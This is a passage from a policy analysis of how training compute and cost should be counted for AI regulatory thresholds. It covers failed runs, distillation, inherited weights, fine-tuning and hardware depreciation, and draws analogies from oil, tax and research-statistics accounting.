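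The company spends the same cash either way, but its first-year results look far worse under successful efforts. This became a political fight after the oil shock of 1973. Congress wanted comparable figures from oil producers, and in 1975 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to arrange them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, required successful efforts in December 1977. Many smaller exploration companies used full cost and protested that the change would cut their reported profits and make it harder to raise money. In 1978 the SEC declined to impose the standard and let companies use either method. The board suspended its requirement early the next year, and American oil companies still have the choice.

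Full cost accounting counts both the abandoned attempt and the experiments, which brings the example run to $336 million. Successful efforts accounting is less straightforward because the treatment depends on what the company knew when it drilled. A company that drills into a proved field capitalises the well even if it turns out dry. An abandoned attempt at a design the developer had already tested resembles that well, while ablations resemble exploration. On this analogy, only the attempt is added to the final run, for a total of $192 million. This is a sensible middle position, because a developer that has committed 50,000 chips to a design is no longer exploring.

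Letting companies choose their accounting method would work badly for a threshold, because AI developers near it would pick the method that gave the smallest total. Oil companies that preferred full cost had the opposite incentive, since they wanted a larger asset on their books.

The 2008 *System of National Accounts*, the international standard for measuring GDP, counts spending on mineral exploration as investment whether or not anyone finds a deposit. The reasoning is that even failed exploration produces information that companies use for years. This treatment is nearly the opposite of the Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by humans. But statisticians want a total for a whole economy, so they don't have to assign the cost of failed exploration to a particular mine.

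Under the regulations for section 174 of the American tax code, which covers research spending, costs also qualify whether or not the research succeeds. The regulations exclude routine quality-control testing of finished products but include testing to find out whether a design works. This definition stayed the same while companies' incentives changed. Companies used to benefit from it because they could deduct research costs at once. From 2022 they had to spread those costs over at least five years, so many would have preferred a narrower definition, until Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

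International Accounting Standard 38, on intangible assets, separates research from development. A company must expense research, the search for new knowledge. It must capitalise development once it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and that the company intends to finish it. It must also leave identified inefficiencies out of the cost of the asset, which would probably exclude an abandoned run. If it can't tell the two phases apart, it treats all spending on the project as research.

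That last rule makes sense for investors, since it stops companies from inflating their assets. Applied to a compute threshold, it would reward poor record-keeping, because a developer that couldn't separate its experiments from its final run would report a lower total. A regulator borrowing from the standard should reverse the default, so that spending counts unless the developer can show it was general research.

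### Which model an experiment belongs to

The main reason to count failed runs, restarts and experiments toward a threshold is to prevent relabelling. If experiments are excluded, a developer gains by calling part of its training an experiment, and the regulator has to dispute the label. Counting all three also suits cluster logs, which record everything the chips do but not the purpose of each run. It is feasible, since the Allen Institute has done it for a family of models with several stages of training.

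Development hours are hard to assign when they serve several models. The institute's 6.85 million development hours served models of two sizes, each released in two variants. The final runs for the 7-billion-parameter models took 0.26 million hours. Dividing the development hours in proportion to final-run hours gives these smaller models a total of 1.46 million hours, and dividing them evenly between the two sizes gives 3.69 million. Counting all the development hours toward the smaller models, on the grounds that they may have benefited from all of that work, gives 7.11 million, nearly five times the lowest total.

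Each method also gives developers different incentives. If developers could split the experiments evenly among their models, they could lower each model's total by releasing more models. In the example, dividing the 72 million hours of experiments among four models leaves 18 million for the one near the threshold, and its total falls from 2.40 × 10^26 operations to 1.63 × 10^26. Counting the full amount toward every model removes that incentive, but it counts the same operations several times.

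A wide count may also be a poor indicator of risk. Two developers could train identical models, one after years of experiments and the other after reading about the results. The models would pose the same risk, but the first developer's count would be several times higher. Denain and Wu similarly argue that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. The gap between the two developers may be smaller than this suggests, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI.

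The final run plus failed attempts at the same design therefore seems the better measure for a threshold that applies to a model. For a threshold that applies to a developer, a broader total that includes experiments is better, because it measures the company's resources and doesn't require the regulator to divide experiments among models. On the broader count, three models like the example would cost about $1.01 billion over 36 months, compared with $432 million for the final runs alone. Those totals could fall on either side of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion test, depending on what counts as AI spending.

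### Careful testing and safety work

Counting experiments toward a threshold could discourage developers from being careful. Epoch AI calls the trial runs before a large final run "derisking runs", because they show which ideas fail while failure is still cheap. Suppose one developer spends 72 million accelerator-hours on such tests and then trains its model in one attempt, which takes another 72 million. Another skips the tests, abandons its first attempt after 20 days and 24 million accelerator-hours, and succeeds on the second with 72 million. If all the runs count, the careful developer reports 144 million accelerator-hours and the careless one 96 million. If only attempts at the final model count, the figures are 72 million and 96 million, which favors the careful developer.

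Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities from their compute and cost totals if those activities only reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing for threats to national security. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a report that outsiders could audit, since companies may present ordinary improvements as safety work.

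Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training. They argue that safety and capability are hard to separate, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. Their objection is convincing for training that changes the model. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so an auditor would have to judge what the developer intended. Evaluations are easier to exempt, because an auditor can check whether a run changed the parameters of the released model.

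The exemption for safety training would also reduce developers' totals only slightly. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, the work done after pre-training to shape its behaviour, took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3's larger model, the reinforcement learning and preference training at the end took about 8% of the final-run hours. Safety training would be only part of either figure. Counting it would matter only to a developer very close to a threshold, who would also have the strongest reason to label other training as safety work.

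## Synthetic data, distillation and reused models

Safety training adds little to a model's compute total, but training another model that it learns from can use many times more compute than its own final run. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's answers gets some of the benefit of the large model's training, but most rules leave that training out of the small model's total.

### How one model uses another's compute

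Synthetic data is the most common route. An existing model generates examples, the developer discards the poor ones, and a new model trains on the rest. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). If the student trains only on the teacher's answers, those answers are synthetic data. The student may also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone.

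A developer can also reuse a model's parameters, usually called weights. It can start a training run from an older model's weights instead of random numbers, merge several models by averaging their weights, or fine-tune a finished model.

Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move, 540 times the roughly 10^11 it used to train on that move, according to Erben and colleagues. Language models rarely search that much, but reinforcement learning is similar because the model has to write many attempts before training can reward the good ones.

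Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Generating a dataset with it takes another 10^25, and training a student model on that dataset takes 2 × 10^25.

| What the student's total includes | Operations | Who would count it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training run | 2 × 10^25 | Erben and colleagues; probably California; the EU if the dataset is public |
| Plus generating the data | 3 × 10^25 | The EU if the dataset is private |
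| Plus training the teacher | 3.3 × 10^26 | Casper and colleagues, if the developer trained the teacher |

Only the last total is above the American threshold of 10^26. The student is above the EU's 10^25 in every row, but a slightly smaller student, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations on data that took 4 × 10^24 to generate, would be below the EU threshold if the data were public and above it if they were private.

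California's answer is only probable, because the statute names reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generated data or teacher models. If a model writes a million attempts during reinforcement learning, the compute for writing them presumably counts, but a developer that saves the same attempts and trains its next model on them can argue that they are only data.

### The EU's rule and its draft

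Under the European Commission's final guidelines of July 2025, a provider counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discards. It doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation, or auxiliary models such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

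Casper and colleagues' comparison of accounting proposals lists the EU among the supporters of counting a teacher model's training. That listing was based on draft guidelines and is now out of date, because the final text explicitly excludes parent models.

Even the draft guidelines gave little support for counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, opened in April 2025, counted compute from methods carried out as part of training or "directly feeding into" it. It gave synthetic data generation as the example and didn't mention distillation. One could argue that a teacher's training feeds into the student, but the draft also left out most work done before the large pre-training run.

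The Commission gives a reason for excluding public data but none for excluding parent models. Excluding parent models fits poorly with its general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, because training the teacher contributes to what the student learns.

Erben and colleagues offer some possible reasons. Nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of a teacher model's training carries over to a student model. A dataset may also come from many models. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, and the owners of many of them have never disclosed how much compute they used for training.

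For auxiliary models, their example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before one of the later stages of its training, a capable outside model such as GPT-4o graded candidate answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting all of GPT-4o's training compute toward Tülu's because of that three-point gain would make the total meaningless.

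The argument is weaker when a company trains a teacher mainly to produce a student, because the company has logs of the teacher's compute and there is only one teacher to trace. Casper and colleagues call leaving out the teacher's compute the "distillation loophole" and would count it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which they say the company partly distilled from its stronger R1, while the widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes R1. The released R1 started from V3's weights, so the teacher was presumably an earlier model in the R1 series. A regulator that counted a teacher's training would have to trace how such models were derived from one another and avoid counting the same operations twice.

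Their rule also covers only what the developer itself spends or buys. A company that distilled its own model would have to count the compute used to train that model, but a competitor that distilled the same model through a paid service would apparently count only the compute behind its queries.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest leaving out the teacher's compute and multiplying the student's own count by up to about ten to account for the compute that reuse saves. The student in the example would then count as up to 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The regulator would only need to know that a teacher was used. But the factor comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it, and a developer near a threshold could dispute any value the regulator chose.

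### Tracing generated data

AI companies objected to counting generated data at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry response to the draft guidelines in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mixture, and that developers can't isolate the compute behind the part that does.

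The Commission kept the requirement, and its rule on discarded samples resolves much of the objection. Because a provider must count everything it generated for a model, it doesn't need to know which samples it kept and can take the total from the logs of the machines that generated the data. The Allen Institute kept a separate record of this kind for Olmo 3.

The objection still partly holds when several models use the same dataset, because the Commission doesn't explain how to divide the compute between them. The Commission also requires a provider to count the compute for rejected examples in a batch of synthetic data it used, but not for a whole batch it discarded as a failed experiment. A developer near a threshold would be tempted to sort its data into small batches and call the bad ones failures.

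The compute behind purchased synthetic data is harder to trace, because the buyer may not know which model generated the data or how many samples the seller rejected. Erben and colleagues point out that the same example could be the best of ten attempts or the best of a hundred, a tenfold difference in compute. They argue that the rule should treat companies the same whether they generate data in-house or buy it. Otherwise a developer could lower its count by having a supplier generate the data.

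They treat the two kinds equally by excluding both. Their test is whether the output would be useful for training another model. Stored text would be, so they treat it like any other dataset, whereas AlphaGo Zero's games are of little use for training any program except the one that played them. They acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act supports the opposite view, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

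Their test gives a strange result for distillation. They would count the compute a teacher uses to produce its probabilities, because they consider those probabilities specific to the model being trained. But a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are the same for every student, so a developer could store them and use them to train ten students. The teacher's output depends on the student only when the student generates the text that the teacher scores.

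The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whether the provider bought the data or made it. The AI Office's draft let providers use documented, reasonable estimates for data they hadn't generated, but the final text instead applies its general 30% margin. That margin is small compared with a tenfold uncertainty about rejected samples. Casper and colleagues would add a separate cost threshold as a backstop, since a buyer that can't count the operations behind a dataset still knows what it paid.

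### Merged and inherited weights

The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights toward a new model that starts from them. This rule is easier to apply because the provider knows which weights it loaded, although it may have to estimate their compute. Starting with a trained model can also save a lot of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saves 20% to 76% of training compute.

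This rule and the exemption for teachers have opposite effects on the count. If the company in the example starts its new model from the teacher's weights and trains for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 3.2 × 10^26. If it trains a student on the teacher's private output instead, the total is 3 × 10^25. The new model could have much the same knowledge either way, but the EU count would differ more than tenfold.

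When merged models share an ancestor, it is unclear how to count the compute used to train that ancestor. For example, a developer might train a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, fine-tune two copies with 3 × 10^24 operations each, and average their weights.

- Counting the base once gives 1.2 × 10^25.
- Adding the full totals of the two copies gives 1.8 × 10^25.
- Taking only the larger copy gives 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

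Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base model's compute only once when models are merged. When a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from trained parts, they would count only the largest part, because the assembly mostly combines abilities that the parts already have. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25 operations, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, and they would add up the compute of all the parts if that happened.

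The Commission doesn't say whether a shared base model's compute counts twice. Counting it once is the better reading, since the chips performed the base model's training operations only once.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Counting is simplest when a developer keeps working on its own model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so the compute count keeps growing. California does the same, and New York has copied California's wording. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later modifications could therefore push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training did not.

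The rules are harder to apply when an outside company modifies the model. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.2 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, and the result seems to be a frontier model in California. But the state defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. On a literal reading, the model would be covered, but it would not make either company a frontier developer.

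The EU calls an outsider that modifies a model a downstream modifier. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The Commission made the test relative because further training on the same amount of data takes more operations in a larger model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

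The two versions of the test can set very different thresholds. A third of the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations is 10^26, so a company that fine-tuned the teacher with 5 × 10^24 operations would be far below the threshold. A company that did the same work without knowing the teacher's compute would be over the threshold that applies when the original compute is unknown. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find a credible estimate of the original compute, and to prefer a high one.

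The AI Office's draft had a further test for models below the systemic-risk threshold. It added the modifier's compute to the original compute and compared the sum with 10^25. The industry submission objected that a small firm could cross the threshold by making a trivial change to a model just below it, and might therefore avoid making minor safety improvements. The final guidelines don't contain the test.

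The objection to the draft was fair, but nobody has assessed the systemic risks of a model below the threshold, and if a modifier who takes it over the threshold has no duties, nobody assesses the modified model either. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and the modification took 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original, so the draft would have covered the modifier and the final test does not. If the original developer had done the same work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

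American bills proposed fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) described the test as mostly relevant to open-source models, which outsiders can download and change. At the example run's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would rarely have changed the result.

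Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original model's training compute, because they found that its effect on general performance became statistically significant at 14.4%, where the gain was about 2%. If Epoch AI is right that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute, this minimum would have excluded it. California's rule has no minimum and would include it. A minimum spares small modifiers some paperwork, but the developer of the original model already has the logs and has little need for a minimum.

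The New York State Senate's 2025 bill went furthest on distillation, though the state later dropped the provision. It covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, which is about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at the example run's prices. The student in the example cost $28 million, so it would have been covered. The teacher only had to be a frontier model, so the bill avoided the problem of attributing the teacher's compute to the student.

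The definition still had gaps. The student had to be smaller than the teacher, with similar or equivalent capabilities. The technique had to be supervised learning, so a teacher that only scored answers during reinforcement learning might not have counted. The teacher also had to qualify by its own compute and cost, so a student's student was exempt. The duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, so a developer whose only such spending was $28 million to distill a rival's model would have had no duties.

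The amended law drops both the distillation test and the cost test, according to Cooley, which presents the change as part of New York's alignment with California. A simpler version of the original distillation test would give a student model its teacher's legal status when the same company trained both. That rule would be easy to check and wouldn't require dividing compute between models.

### Open models and data

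Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to create open resources that a developer gets for free. These resources are often poorly documented, and because anyone can use them, they provide a baseline of capability whether or not one more developer builds on them.

Without a further condition, a developer could use the exemption to avoid counting its own compute. It could train a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, publish the weights, and then train the published model for another 3 × 10^25. The true total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the developer would report only 3 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count compute for any model the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before the new model's development begins. Their definition of a developer includes formal partners, so a company couldn't avoid the count by building on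 a partner's recent release.

A developer could wait seven months to qualify for the exemption, but the base model would be older by then and rivals would be using it too. A fixed period is easy to check because the release date is public. The exemption is riskier when the open model is very large. A developer could add 9 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 and report only the added operations. The reported total would fall below the American threshold, even though the base model was already above it and the new model is stronger. Casper and colleagues leave this case to regulators and mention SB 1047's separate fine-tuning test as one option.

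The EU exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data but counts the compute used to train public weights. The difference makes sense, since a developer may not notice synthetic text in a web crawl but knows when it is loading weights. However, the data exemption has no six-month condition, so on the wording of the guidelines, a provider could publish its own synthetic dataset the day before training on it and leave out the compute that produced it.

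### Inherited cost in tax and research statistics

Tax authorities have long dealt with owners who try to reset an asset's history by moving it. In American tax law, an asset's basis is the amount the owner is treated as having invested in it, less the depreciation already deducted. Suppose a company has a machine with a basis of $40 million and a market value of $90 million. If it sells the machine to an unrelated buyer, it pays tax on a gain of $50 million, and the buyer starts with a basis of $90 million. If it moves the machine into a subsidiary it controls in exchange for shares, it usually pays no tax, and the subsidiary takes over the old basis of $40 million, which is called carryover basis. Otherwise, the group could deduct the extra $50 million without having paid tax on the gain.

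Carryover basis supports counting inherited weights in full when they come from the same company or an affiliate. The transfer doesn't change how the model was made, so it shouldn't change the count. Carryover basis also supports the six-month condition, because a company that publishes a model and then reuses it has in effect transferred the model to itself.

It fits distillation less well, because a transferred machine leaves its old owner, while a teacher model can be reused to train a hundred students. If each student were assigned a share of the teacher's compute in proportion to its use of the teacher, that share would be small. A teacher that spent 1% of its lifetime output on the student's data would add 3 × 10^24 operations to the student's own 3 × 10^25, for a total of 3.3 × 10^25. This is a sensible way to divide a cost but a poor measure of capability, because the student may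 have acquired much of the teacher's capability from that 1%.

Research statisticians have the opposite worry, that the same work will be counted twice. Governments survey research spending using the OECD's Frascati Manual. Suppose a firm does $10 million of research itself and pays a laboratory $4 million to do more. If both reported everything they spent on research, the total would be $18 million, but only $14 million of research took place. Under the manual, each organisation therefore reports the research it performs separately from the research it pays others to do, and the national total includes only the research performed.

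The same method works for compute. If ten student models each counted the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations, their totals would include 3 × 10^27 operations of teacher training, ten times what the chips performed. This repeated counting doesn't matter for a threshold on a single model, because a regulator compares each model with the threshold separately. It matters for a company's total spending, as in the FRONTIER Act, where the teacher should count once. A developer could report its own operations on one line and those used to produce bought data and borrowed weights on another. The regulator would use both lines to judge a model and only the first to add up compute across companies.

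## Depreciation of hardware the developer owns

The counts in the last three sections were in operations or accelerator-hours, but a cost threshold is in dollars. A developer that rents its chips can get the price of a run from its bill. One that owns the 50,000 accelerators in the example run paid $2 billion for them, perhaps months before the run started, and will use them for years afterwards. It has to decide how much of the $2 billion to assign to the run's 60 days.

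Companies use depreciation to spread the price of a machine over the years they expect to use it. The developer's choice of useful life can by itself determine whether the example run costs more or less than the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and New York's original law.

### From the purchase price to the cost of a run

The simplest method is straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount for every hour:

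hourly charge = (P − S) / (Y × 8,760 × h)

P is the purchase price, S is the residual value (what the developer expects to resell the chip for), Y is the useful life in years, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and h is the share of those hours the chip is in use.

With a five-year life (43,800 hours), no residual value and no idle time, a $40,000 accelerator depreciates by about $0.91 an hour. Over 72 million accelerator-hours, that comes to $66 million. Power and upkeep at $0.30 an hour add $21.6 million, so the run costs about $87 million.

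| Useful life | Hardware charge | With power and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $110 million | $131 million |
| Four years | $82 million | $104 million |
| Five years | $66 million | $87 million |
| Six years | $55 million | $76 million |
| Whole purchase charged to the run | $2 billion | $2.02 billion |

The total exceeds $100 million if the hardware's useful life is shorter than about 4.2 years. The last row doesn't make sense for chips that are later used for other work, but it shows roughly what a newcomer would have to raise to train the model on its own hardware.

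Residual value can cancel the difference between a short life and a long one. A company that sells its chips after three years for 40% of their price depreciates $24,000 per chip, or $8,000 a year. A company that keeps them for five years and then gets nothing for them also charges $8,000 a year, so both arrive at $87 million. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes a similar point in defence of the big cloud companies, which depreciate their servers over different periods. But nobody can check a forecast of resale prices until the sale, which may be years after a regulator needed the figure.

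Idle time raises the charge because the cost of idle hours is added to the hours in use. This is separate from the 40% utilisation in the operation count, since a chip can be busy every hour of the day at 40% of its peak speed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of what it costs to run AI models, sets h at 1 so that comparisons between machines are fair, but real clusters have some idle time. GPUs on France's Jean Zay supercomputer are busy 85% to 94% of the time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). At those rates, the example run would cost between $92 million and $99 million with a five-year life, and it would pass $100 million if the chips were busy less than about 84% of the time. If a developer charges idle hours to no run, on the grounds that they belong to none in particular, part of the $2 billion is left out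 of every model's cost.

The assumed $0.30 an hour for electricity and maintenance is plausible. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts annual maintenance at 3% of the purchase price, which is $0.14 an hour for a $40,000 accelerator. That leaves $0.16 for electricity, enough for 1.6 kilowatts at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Buildings add little to the cost of the run. If the data centre cost $10,000 per accelerator, the run's share would be $5.5 million with the building depreciated over 15 years, or $3.3 million over 25 years. Staff cost far more than buildings. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including equity given to employees. At 29%, $87 million of hardware and power would come with about $36 million of staff costs. Under SB 1047 and New York's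 original law, only compute costs counted towards the threshold, so staff costs would have been excluded.

### Higher charges in the early years

Accelerated methods charge more at the start. The best-known one, double-declining balance, takes a fixed fraction of whatever value is left:

charge in year t = (2 / Y) × value left at the start of year t

With a five-year life the fraction is 40%. The charge on a $40,000 accelerator is $16,000 in its first year, $9,600 in its second and $5,760 in its third. The example run therefore costs $153 million on new chips, just over $100 million on year-old chips and $69 million on two-year-old chips. The developer's total charge over the five years is the same as under the straight-line method.

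Accelerated depreciation probably suits a training-cost threshold better than straight-line depreciation. Developers want their newest chips for their largest runs and can move older ones to lighter work. Jean Zay's operators do much the same, using hardware intensively for five to six years and then for less demanding jobs for several more. Straight-line depreciation charges no more for an hour of frontier training than for an hour of light work four years later, so it assigns part of the training's cost to the light work. The drawback of accelerated depreciation is that a developer can lower the cost of a run by scheduling it on last year's chips.

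### Cottier and colleagues' method

Outsiders don't have a company's books, and the useful life recorded there is the company's own choice anyway. Cottier and colleagues, who worked with Epoch AI, instead estimated costs from public prices and based depreciation on how fast chips lose market value.

They multiply the earliest known price of the GPU by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers, which roughly doubles the price. The example's $40,000 per installed accelerator would correspond to a bare chip price of just under $20,000.

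Next they work out what the chip is worth when training begins. Newer chips offer more computing for the same money, and Cottier and colleagues put this improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A chip therefore keeps 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its value after one year. The run is then charged with the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

cost ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

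The last two factors convert the yearly improvement into a continuous rate of loss in value, 32% a year. If the example run uses newly released chips, the hardware charge is $106 million. If the run starts a year later, the chips are worth about $29,000 each and the charge is $77 million. The formula assumes the chips lose value linearly during the run. An exact calculation gives $103 million for the new chips, so the linear approximation is close.

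Finally, they add electricity, calculated from the chip's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws, the data centre's overhead and the local price. With the example's figure of $21.6 million for power and upkeep instead, the run costs $128 million on new chips. A year later, the same run with the same number of operations costs $98 million, which puts it under $100 million.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, on hardware that had cost $800 million to buy. Their estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra was $30 million, but that figure is less certain because Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Such a chip can be priced at what it costs to make or at what a comparable GPU sells for. For the fourth-generation TPU, these methods gave $2,203 and $12,119, and Cottier and colleagues used a geometric mean of $5,176. A cost threshold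 would need a rule for pricing these chips, because a more than fivefold difference in purchase price matters more than any disagreement about useful lives.

Their method leaves out the data centre building, the cost of acquiring training data and interest on the money spent. It also ignores chip failures, because they found the effect of failures small compared with that of hardware progress.

To estimate the full cost of developing a model, Cottier and colleagues assumed that development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Later figures, which Denain and Wu collected for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax and the Allen Institute recorded for Olmo 3, imply 4.4 to about 10 times. How fast chips lose value is less settled. The 0.14 figure is based on chips' speed on 32-bit numbers, but newer chips have since made extra gains from less precise formats, which would make old chips lose value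 faster. Later studies also differ on how long hardware lasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses three years in its worked example, while the Lucie study spreads the emissions from making the hardware over ten. The example run would cost $131 million with a three-year life and $54 million with a ten-year life.

### How companies have set server lives

American and international accounting rules both let a company estimate an asset's useful life, which is the period over which the company expects to use it. Two companies can therefore properly assign different useful lives to identical machines. The largest buyers of servers have often changed their estimates.

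| Company and year | Server life | Depreciation that year | Net income that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | Four to five years | $3.6 billion lower | $2.8 billion higher |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2023 | Four to six years | $3.7 billion lower | $2.8 billion higher |
| Alphabet, 2023 | Four to six years | $3.9 billion lower | $3.0 billion higher |
| Amazon, 2024 | Five to six years | $3.2 billion lower | $2.5 billion higher |
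| Meta, 2025 | Five to five and a half years | $2.9 billion lower | $2.6 billion higher |
| Amazon, 2025, some equipment | Six to five years | $1.4 billion higher | $1.0 billion lower |

The Amazon rows come from the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and the Meta row from the annual report quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Alphabet's profit figures come from Sumability's *Alphabet Earnings* (2024). Alphabet had already extended its servers' expected life from three years to four in 2021, as Converge Digest reported, so the expected life doubled in about two years.

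Alphabet and Microsoft both extended their depreciation period from four years to six. A developer that made the same change would cut the example run's cost from $104 million to $76 million without changing the chips or the work they do.

The developer could get an even lower figure by extending the chips' assumed life partway through. Companies apply a new estimate only from the date of the change. Suppose a developer records $10,000 of depreciation per accelerator in each of the first two years, based on a four-year life, and then extends the life to six years. It spreads the remaining $20,000 over the next four years, at $5,000 a year. A run in the third year would cost $63 million, which is $13 million less than if the developer had assumed six years from the start.

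In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed useful life of most of its servers, while Amazon shortened that of some of its own, citing the pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. The companies may use their machines differently. Meta doesn't rent computing power to outsiders and can keep using old servers to choose advertisements, whereas Amazon's customers can ask for the latest chips. A regulator would still have to accept different costs for the same training run, depending on which company carried it out.

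The assumed life of a building can also affect reported figures. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The effect on profit was small, but the change reclassified some of its future leases. If a lease covers most of a building's life, accountants treat it much like a purchase and include it in capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so with the longer life it counts as ordinary rent. *Microsoft*, a newsletter post on the company's results, reports that expected capital spending for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion with no change in the underlying plans. A threshold on capital spending would not have counted the difference.

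### The dispute over AI chips

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated the shortfall at about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that AI chips go out of date much sooner than the five or six years the companies assume in their accounts, so today's profits are too high and later ones will be lower.

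Cooper doubts that the estimates are unreasonable. A company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to raise its depreciation or book a loss when it scraps the equipment, and explain either one to investors. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. Jean Zay's five to six years of heavy use also count against the idea that the hardware wears out sooner, although a public research centre has less reason than a cloud company to replace chips that still work.

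Cooper does fault the American rules for not requiring companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, as international standards do. If the chips are half the price of the example's hardware and last four years, while the servers and network last eight, depreciating the parts separately would put the cost of a run in the early years at $83 million, compared with $76 million using a single six-year life.

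Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, takes neither side. A chip that still works may be economically obsolete because a rival can do the same job more cheaply on a newer one. Conversely, a company that replaces its chips quickly hasn't shown that the old ones lost their value.

A cost threshold for training raises a narrower question than the one Burry and his critics are arguing about. A chip could be profitable for six years but good enough for frontier training for only two or three. Nadella could then be right about how long a chip stays useful, and Burry's supporters about how soon its most valuable work ends. The self-correction Cooper describes also comes too late for a threshold. If a developer assumes a five-year life, reports $87 million and then scraps the chips after three years, its accounts show the loss in the year of scrapping. The figure reported to the regulator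 stays at $87 million, although the run's share on a three-year life was $131 million.

### Tax schedules and national statistics

American tax law puts computers in a five-year class, regardless of how long a company expects them to last or what they will resell for. The set deductions are 20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76% of the price, spread over six tax years because the schedule treats the first as half a year. On this schedule, the example run's share, including power and upkeep, would be $127 million in the second year and $41 million in the sixth.

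Most large buyers no longer need the schedule. The tax act of July 2025 lets a company deduct the whole price of equipment in the year it starts using it, if it acquired the equipment after 19 January 2025. The provision has no end date. Meta (2025) said it expected the act to reduce its federal tax payments significantly. Congress meant the deduction to encourage investment, and it is a poor measure of what a run costs. The example run's 60 days would include $329 million of hardware cost in the first year but none in the second, when the whole run would cost $22 million.

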